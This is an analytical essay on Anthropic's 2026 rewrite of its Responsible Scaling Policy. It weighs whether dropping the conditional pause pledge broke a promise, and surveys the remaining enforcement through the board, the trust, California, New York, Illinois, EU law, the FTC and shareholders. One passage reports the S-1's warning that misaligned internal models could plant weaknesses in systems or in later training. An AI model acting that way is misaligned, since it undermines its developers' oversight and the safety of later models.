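Critics most often cite an October 2023 exchange in the comments under Karnofsky's post on pausing. A reader complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, for how long, or what safeguards would let it continue. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger as replying that the conditions were "very clear", suggesting that the reader hadn't read the policy, and complaining of "exceedingly lazy takes".

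Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, then argued that the security requirements were a checklist Anthropic could complete whenever it liked. The work would be expensive, but he couldn't imagine the company wanting to continue and being unable to. Hubinger conceded that this was a "relatively weak commitment in terms of a scaling pause" and that a lot depended on ASL-4, which Anthropic had yet to define. But he insisted that Anthropic had committed to pause in some circumstances, and thought there was a reasonable chance that it would have to.

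The full exchange is less damning than the lines people quote. Hubinger admitted the pledge had limits, and the two men mostly argued about whether its conditions would ever force a pause, not whether Anthropic might remove them. A comment Hubinger made in March 2024 is better evidence of a promise because it describes what Anthropic would do. He said the company would write its commitments and then "scale and deploy only within the confines of the RSP".

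### Tied to the mast

Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't steer toward the Sirens, however much he wants to. Someone who hears this comparison will expect the company to keep its promise even after it changes its mind.

A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says Anthropic employees told him to hold the company to its thresholds. At most, they added that the policy would change as the company learned what worked. He says nobody told him the policy depended on other companies adopting something similar.

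Employees also told Habryka that Anthropic was aiming to protect its models from state-backed hackers and would pause if it couldn't. He thought such protection was unachievable and predicted that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it. He says they dismissed this and told him to defer to Jason Clinton, one of the company's security leaders.

These are one critic's recollections of private conversations, but Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, confirms the general picture. He wrote that much of version 1.0, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound "much more ironclad" than they do in version 3.0. He said this showed "pretty poor judgement" and included himself in the criticism. Karnofsky, who joined the company in 2025, couldn't recall hearing such assurances firsthand, but guessed that the complaints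 were at least partly true. He also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it would pause alone.

Some employees therefore almost certainly presented the pledge as firmer than it was. The remaining dispute is mostly about what their statements obliged the company to do.

### A statement about the text

Hubinger responded in 2026 that critics were misusing his comment. He had been answering a claim that the policy didn't state its conditions for a pause, when it did. He had not said that Anthropic would never change those conditions. He added that he had always presented regulation as essential to the plan. Since such regulation had become very unlikely, he thought people should now expect less from policies like this one.

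Habryka replied that the reader had asked when Anthropic would "actually" pause. He said that depended mostly on whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea, which the policy did not list as a condition. He compared this to a hypothetical case on his own website, LessWrong. Suppose a user worries that the site might pass private messages to outsiders, and Habryka answers that the privacy policy clearly commits it never to do so. A week later he changes the policy and hands over the messages. His answer was accurate about the document but useless to the user, who wanted to know what the site would do.

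The comparison is fair on that point, but it makes Anthropic's conduct look worse than it was. The user in the example learns of the change too late, whereas Anthropic announced its change before it had declared any model too dangerous to train or deploy under the old rules, so people had some time to adjust. This reduces the harm but doesn't settle whether there was a breach, because in contract law, telling someone in advance that you won't do what you agreed to can itself be a breach.

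Hubinger is probably right about what his 2023 comment literally meant, and Habryka is probably right about how most readers would have understood it. The philosopher Robert Long thought the two men disagreed mainly about the word "commitment". But he also thought that anyone who had called these policies commitments either should have fought the change or should admit that Anthropic had decided to break one.

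### A first version

Karnofsky's defense relies less on the wording. He says that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy and included escape clauses, and that he always expected such policies to work mainly by influencing regulation. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky, unlike other people at Anthropic, was clear and consistent about this.

Karnofsky also says that a completely new kind of policy was bound to change a great deal. He says that other projects he has worked on became almost unrecognizable, and that he would never have agreed that only the details of this one could change. A commenter called aysja objected that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the if-then commitments that had been the main reason to support the policy. Version 1.0 supports this objection, since Anthropic wrote in it that it expected most updates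 to be incremental.

Karnofsky wishes people would ask only whether a revision is good, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had thought about later changes the way his critics do.

That is a sensible way to treat a plan, but not a promise. If you promise to help a friend move, you have a reason to turn up even when something better comes along. If you consider only what would be best on the day, your promise makes no difference. Mowshowitz also argues that outsiders could do little to enforce Anthropic's pledge except get angry if the company broke it, and that Karnofsky treats their anger as another reason to avoid such commitments.

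However, Karnofsky is right that this anger has a cost. If a company loses its reputation whenever it loosens a safety policy, other companies will promise less and might keep rules that no longer make sense. Outsiders could reduce this problem by reacting more mildly when a company changes a policy it had clearly described as provisional from the start.

### Who relied on the pledge?

Aysja wrote that many people had relied on the pledge, for example when making career decisions. Karnofsky replied that he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what and who made important plans because of it. He said he had mostly seen people quote Hubinger.

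The public answers to his request are incomplete, and the clearest evidence concerns recruitment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, asked whether Anthropic had used the commitments to hire people who cared about safety. Thomas answered that the policy "definitely played some role", though he thought talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. Ó hÉigeartaigh also thought it plausible that the pledge had helped attract investors who cared about safety, but he couldn't confirm it. Thomas declined to discuss fundraising.

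Habryka makes a much larger claim, that the whole field reorganized itself around if-then commitments. He estimated that about 60 percent of its talent and funding went into plans of that kind, including at METR and Apollo, which could supply the tests that would trigger a pause. Others disputed this:

- Karnofsky replied that work on testing models began before the idea of if-then commitments, has other benefits, and never employed most people in AI safety.
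- Beth Barnes, who founded METR, thought that only two or three of its current staff had left full-time technical safety jobs to join.
- Habryka himself later said he had overstated some of his figures, and put the policy's share of the work at Anthropic at perhaps 15 to 20 percent.

He also believes the security pledge misled people about China. Some people he spoke to wanted American companies to stay ahead, and he told them that China would steal the models. They answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing this, so preventing it must be possible. But another commenter, who had discussed the same security goal with funders and policy researchers, had never heard any of them mention Anthropic's policy. That commenter thought a RAND report had been more influential.

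None of these accounts names a person who took a job, made a grant or dropped a campaign because of the pledge. Such people may exist and have good reasons to stay silent, especially if they now own shares in Anthropic. Karnofsky's question is still fair, because the harm from a broken promise depends largely on what people did believing it would be kept.

Another kind of reliance is easier to document. In 2023, Hubinger argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that people who wanted a pause should support these policies, which might "live or die" depending on public support. Anyone who followed this advice instead of campaigning for a moratorium gave Anthropic political support partly in return for a conditional pause, and can't easily make up for the two and a half years of campaigning they missed.

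### Did Anthropic correct the impression?

Anthropic's record on this question is poor. Thomas says many staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 by January 2025. Even more could see near-final drafts for at least three months before the release. Outsiders learned of the change on 24 February 2026. Mowshowitz reports that the board had approved it only "very recently".

A company doesn't have to announce every idea its staff discuss, and the pledge remained in force until the board voted. But during that year Amodei said publicly that the commitments had held up well, and the spokesperson quoted in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* stressed how hard the policy was to change. Neither statement gave any sign that people inside the company were discussing whether to drop the central promise.

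Some employees were more candid. Thomas recalls being fairly open for some time about his view that Anthropic was unlikely to pause alone. The company could have told job candidates and critics much the same without revealing any draft.

Ó hÉigeartaigh asked when Anthropic had decided that its commitments depended on a favorable environment. Thomas answered that there was no such moment, that no version of the policy had made clear what a "commitment" was, and that the early ones had ambiguities "you could drive a truck through". This lack of clarity makes deliberate deception less likely. But Anthropic wrote those ambiguities and benefited when people read them generously, so it had a duty to clear them up.

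### An earlier dispute about the frontier

Anthropic had faced a similar accusation before. In its early years, many people believed it had promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. They understood this to mean that it would build powerful models for safety research but would not release anything better than its competitors already had.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away from talking to Amodei with the impression that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. So did the essayist Gwern Branwen, who discussed the subject with Amodei in October 2022. Anthropic's first two public models did not advance the frontier, but in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which by Anthropic's own account did. Some employees later said that holding back had been a priority at the time but never an explicit commitment.

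Mowshowitz had the same impression, and says he saw no sign that anyone at Anthropic tried to correct it, although the company knew people were making major life decisions because of it. Ruben Bloom, another critic, recalls being told by employees in 2022 to worry less because Anthropic would not push the frontier. When the company abandoned that idea, Bloom says, the RSP became the reason to trust it.

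As Habryka points out, the frontier promise was largely made in private, so outsiders can't easily tell whether Amodei gave his word or his listeners heard what they wanted to hear. The pause pledge was in a published policy that Anthropic called a public commitment. But Anthropic also published a clause reserving the right to change course on the RSP, and it never published one for the frontier promise. The earlier case is weaker evidence of what Anthropic said, but it makes the second misunderstanding harder to excuse, because by 2024 the company knew that people treated its informal assurances as promises.

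### Who saw it coming?

Several people say they expected Anthropic to drop the pledge. Some left better evidence than others.

Mikhail Samin published a long attack on Anthropic on 29 November 2025, three months before version 3.0. Samin listed commitments that Anthropic had already removed from the policy and argued that the company used the document more for communication than as a set of rules it would follow when they were inconvenient. Samin came very close to predicting the rewrite by asking employees whether Anthropic's leaders would really keep their promises if that meant falling behind in the race.

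Habryka, who was skeptical, set up a prediction market after his 2023 exchange with Hubinger on whether the security promises in version 1.0 would ever make Anthropic stop scaling for a month or more. They would decide the result together, and if they disagreed, Habryka would ask people on a list that included Karnofsky. Traders, who used play money, put the chance of a pause at 21 percent in one snapshot and 11 percent in a later one, both from before version 3.0. By April 2026 it was close to zero, according to Mowshowitz.

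But the market is an imperfect test of whether people expected Anthropic to drop its pledge. Under its rules, the answer would be no if Anthropic replaced the commitments with ones that weren't clearly stronger, or if it kept every promise and had its security ready on time. Traders could therefore have bet on no whether or not they trusted the company.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could cause human extinction, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever had the "tiniest credence" in the policy. He asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty. A LessWrong reader then looked for a public statement from before the rewrite in which he had called it that, and couldn't find one. Habryka recalled Yudkowsky making several predictions of this kind at a 2024 conference, in front of perhaps 30 people, including Anthropic staff. This is some evidence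 for Yudkowsky's claim, but outsiders can't check exactly what he predicted or how confident he was.

Yudkowsky also claimed more broadly that, as far as he could recall, AI companies that promise to do something safe and expensive in the future always break the promise when the time comes. OpenAI is a partial counterexample, since it paused some work in August 2026 when its own promise to halt might have applied.

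Mowshowitz predicts that Anthropic will go ahead with almost any model, and has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. Anthropic's November delay is the first real evidence against his prediction, though it may be too short to meet his condition.

### What happened to trust

Some safety researchers reacted harshly. Habryka said Anthropic had failed so many times to set reasonable expectations that it was hard to have a relationship with the company that wasn't adversarial, though he welcomed Karnofsky's essay as a start. Rob Bensinger, a longtime writer on AI risk, thought he might have predicted AI companies' behavior better if he had assumed that their idealistic staff would rationalize breaking promises. One reader of Mowshowitz's post had stopped taking Anthropic's corporate statements at face value, but was also upset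 that people punished Anthropic more for breaking safety promises than they punished OpenAI for not taking safety seriously.

Others became more favorable. The researcher known as davidad wrote that voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024, when they might have led to an international agreement, but that racing was now the best option for most people alive. Williams and Freund warmed to the new policy as they studied it. All these people chose to comment, so their views don't show how common either reaction was.

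Organizations' actions after the policy was rewritten are more informative. METR had more reason than most to feel let down, yet it sent staff to work inside Anthropic that fall, so the rewrite did not end their cooperation. But METR went there to check Anthropic's claims, which requires much less trust than relying on a promise.

The public evidence of staff views comes from a few people who mostly support the change. Thomas felt "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of version 1.0, although he considers version 3.0 a substantial improvement. This evidence would not include people who left over the change, or who stayed and said nothing.

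Mowshowitz feared that the rewrite would make rivals less willing to make sacrifices for safety and make it harder for companies and governments to coordinate. So far, rivals have shown little public sign of this. OpenAI has since paused some of its work and proposed shared safety checks. The effect on policymakers is harder to see because lawmakers had many other reasons to distrust voluntary promises from AI companies.

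### Right to change, and still a breach

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said Anthropic was right to abandon it. He wants the company to stop building more powerful models and campaign for a pause, but thinks the RSP would be a strange reason to do so, because it would look as if Anthropic had accidentally committed itself to leaving the race and now wanted to hold everyone else back. Mowshowitz says essentially nobody wants the company to pause senselessly just because it once said it would. Both also prefer that Anthropic change the policy openly rather than quietly.

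They disagree with Karnofsky about what consequences Anthropic should face for the change. Mowshowitz argues that a company can be right to break a promise and still deserve consequences for breaking it, since it was also responsible for making a promise it was unlikely to keep. He mainly means that people should have less trust in its next promise.

Anthropic does not seem to have violated the text of its policy, and people who had read the escape clause had fair warning that the pledge was conditional. But some employees gave outsiders much firmer assurances, and the company appears to have benefited from those assurances and done too little to correct them. Anthropic therefore seems to have broken a promise to the people who heard them, and a weaker promise to the wider public, because it had called the pledge a commitment while keeping the right to withdraw it.

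The argument soon moved on to the new policy. When Thomas wrote that Anthropic was "committed" to reporting on certain internal models under version 3.0, Habryka and Mowshowitz both objected to the word and suggested "intending". Another reader proposed saying that this was Anthropic's policy, since everyone understands that a company can change its policies. Employees could have described the pause as a policy in 2023, but that would have reassured fewer people.

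## Can anyone enforce what remains?

Anthropic's directors could stop any of its models at any time, because a board can overrule or replace its chief executive. But the Responsible Scaling Policy seldom requires them to. States can punish Anthropic under their laws on AI safety frameworks for a false statement or a missing report, but those laws don't set a level of danger at which it has to stop. European law comes closer to setting one.

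### Inside the company

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually hear about a decision on a model only after it is made, but the trust has more power over who sits on the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock offering, the trustees can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. If they thought a model was too dangerous, they could appoint directors who would withdraw it. This would be drastic and probably too slow to prevent a release.

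The founders could also resist. Their jointly owned company holds 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The company would still owe this money if it stopped releasing models, so any director who favored a long pause would have to consider it.

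Employees can report a suspected violation, and Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and protect them from retaliation. If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, it must go to at least one board member. But employees can only report breaches of the policy, which now contains few rules that a dangerous release would break. An employee who thinks a model is too risky may have nothing to report if Anthropic followed the required steps.

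The yearly outside review has the same limit, because it covers only procedure, such as whether a Risk Report reached the trustees. Anthropic first promised these reviews in October 2024, so about two should have happened by now. The policy doesn't require the company to publish them, and none appears to be public.

### California: keep to your framework, or change it

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It grew out of SB 1047, a more demanding bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He then asked a group of experts to suggest another approach (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, though it would have preferred a federal law (Anthropic, 2025).

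The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ calculations. Such a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the law settles three questions about it:

- **Must the developer follow it?** Yes. It has to "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework.
- **Can it change the framework?** Yes. If the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.
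- **Can the state order a pause?** No. The law sets no maximum level of risk and gives no official the power to hold back a model.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly match what these summaries should contain, so the law now requires the company to disclose part of what it already volunteers, though mostly to officials.

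SB 53 also gives some employees stronger protection than a company policy can. Those who work on the most serious risks can report concerns about a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general and sue if the company punishes them for it.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation for breaking the rules on frameworks and reports. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo, or about $1 million every eight minutes, so bad publicity would probably hurt the company more than a fine.

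### Why Anthropic has two policies

SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published the framework shortly before the law took effect, to meet its duties under SB 53 and other rules. The company said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what it believes best practices should be, even where they differ from the law.

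There are ordinary reasons for this. SB 53 counts an incident as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The Responsible Scaling Policy addresses much larger disasters, such as threats to humanity's existence. A company would also have a reason to set less ambitious goals if it had to put all of them in a legally binding document.

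Because the voluntary policy is separate from the compliance framework, Anthropic can break a promise that appears only in the policy without violating SB 53's duty to follow a framework. The separation also let Anthropic rewrite the policy in February 2026 without having to justify the change to California, although it did publish its reasons. Drake Thomas says near-final drafts of version 3.0 were already circulating among staff around the time the compliance framework came out. That timing doesn't show that Anthropic separated the documents to make the rewrite easier, even though the separation had that effect.

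The compliance framework is broader than the voluntary policy in some areas. It covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, which Anthropic removed from the voluntary policy two months later. The law now requires Anthropic to follow a written approach to these dangers.

The voluntary policy is still partly subject to the law. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements, in any document, about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. Anthropic could face a penalty if it knowingly described a safeguard it didn't have in a Risk Report. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception might well cover the February report's failure to mention the gap in the biological filters, if Anthropic had no good reason to suspect the gap.

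### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The final law follows California's approach, so a developer must keep to its framework but can revise it. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

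Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A legal requirement is harder to drop than a company's promise to hire a reviewer. An auditor could find that a developer had ignored its own framework, but that finding doesn't stop the developer from training or releasing a model. If Illinois lets developers revise their frameworks as freely as California does, a developer could also respond to a bad audit by lowering its standard.

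### Europe can take a model off the market

The European Union's AI Act applies to developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe. They can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, as Anthropic has done. The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to write and implement a framework for severe risks. They can change the framework, but must explain the changes and send the new text to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

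The Code also contains the closest equivalent in current law to the old pledge. A signatory agrees to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, it must reduce them first, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model. The commitment applies whether or not the developer is ahead of its competitors.

The main weakness is still that each company writes its own test of what is acceptable and is the first to apply it. But in Europe a regulator can disagree. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict or recall it. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion.

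The Commission can withdraw a model only from the European market. Anthropic could keep selling the model elsewhere, and the Commission would struggle to regulate a model used only inside the company's San Francisco offices. Still, losing European sales would be expensive, and a company may prefer fixing a problem before release to building a separate product for one region.

### Was it deceptive?

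The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead American consumers. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency was investigating the two companies for possible consumer protection violations. It had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency also wanted Anthropic's executives to testify.

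The probe could therefore cover what Anthropic says about its safeguards. Falsely telling customers that a protection was working would be an ordinary matter for the FTC. No public report shows that the agency is looking at the end of the pause pledge, which would be a harder case. The FTC would have to show that Anthropic's statements were likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. Anthropic could answer that it had published the escape clause and its right to revise the policy, and that few people choose a chatbot because its maker might one day stop training.

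The FTC has sometimes treated a changed promise as unfair. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, an education company, of applying a weaker privacy policy to information that customers had provided under the old one. Those customers had given something up in return for the original promise. Employees and political supporters have the best claim to have done the same for Anthropic's pledge, but the FTC mainly protects consumers.

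If the agency found deception, it could do more than impose a fine. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models developed with users' photos, after accusing the company of misleading those users. A similar order against a frontier developer would be extraordinary, and would punish past deception without setting a general limit on dangerous models. Axios reported that Anthropic warned the probe could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

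### What shareholders can do

Since November 2026, Anthropic has also had public investors. If a company's offering documents contain a material falsehood or omit something important, buyers of the shares can sue for their losses. This gives Anthropic a strong reason to be accurate, and its filing is unusually frank. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that risks take up about 94 pages of the roughly 300-page filing. Anthropic warns that misaligned models used inside the company could introduce weaknesses into its systems or the training of later models, and that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline".

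The disclosures about the policy became more specific over two weeks. Zinner compares the three versions:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warns that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterward.
- On 2 November, it admits that this has already happened.
- On 10 November, when it reports meeting its threshold for automated research, it removes a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

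Two days later, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors therefore got important safety news from a legal filing before the company explained it to the public.

But frank warnings also protect the company, because investors can hardly say they were misled about a danger that Anthropic described to them, or about a policy described in its own text as a "living document" that the board can change. Securities law also protects investors' money rather than the public, so shareholders could sue over a long pause that Anthropic had planned and failed to mention, as well as over a hidden danger.

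Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation also gives shareholders a way to sue. Its directors must balance profit against both the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed company sue to enforce this duty if together they own at least 2 percent of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Many investors could qualify, but they would probably lose. Courts defer to directors who are well informed and have no personal stake in a decision, unless no sensible person would have approved it. The duty is more useful as a defense, because directors who chose to pause could cite it if shareholders complained about lost profits.

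### Has the law replaced the pledge?

Anthropic argued in its post on SB 53 that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improve or competition increases. This is largely right for transparency, since a large developer can no longer decide to publish nothing. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* described the bill's requirements as familiar ones with "legal teeth". Williams and Freund count eleven companies that adopted frameworks after Anthropic did, and agree with Anthropic that such frameworks helped shape the laws. But much of what Anthropic now offers, including the detailed goals in its Roadmap, goes further than the law requires, and Anthropic could still withdraw it.

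Even the legal duties may not last, because Congress could override the state laws that impose them. In its proposals for federal regulation, Anthropic opposes this unless the federal rules are at least as strong as the strictest measures it recommends.

Critics care more about what the laws leave out. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, complains that Anthropic opposed SB 1047 and then endorsed the "far weaker" SB 53. This is a little unfair, since Anthropic eventually said the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs. But SB 1047, unlike SB 53, would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could have asked a court to enforce this. This would have made part of the pause pledge legally binding, whatever a company's competitors did.

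SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping the pledge, even if Anthropic had included it in its compliance framework. The company would have had 30 days to publish the new text and explain the change, and in February 2026 it did both on the same day.
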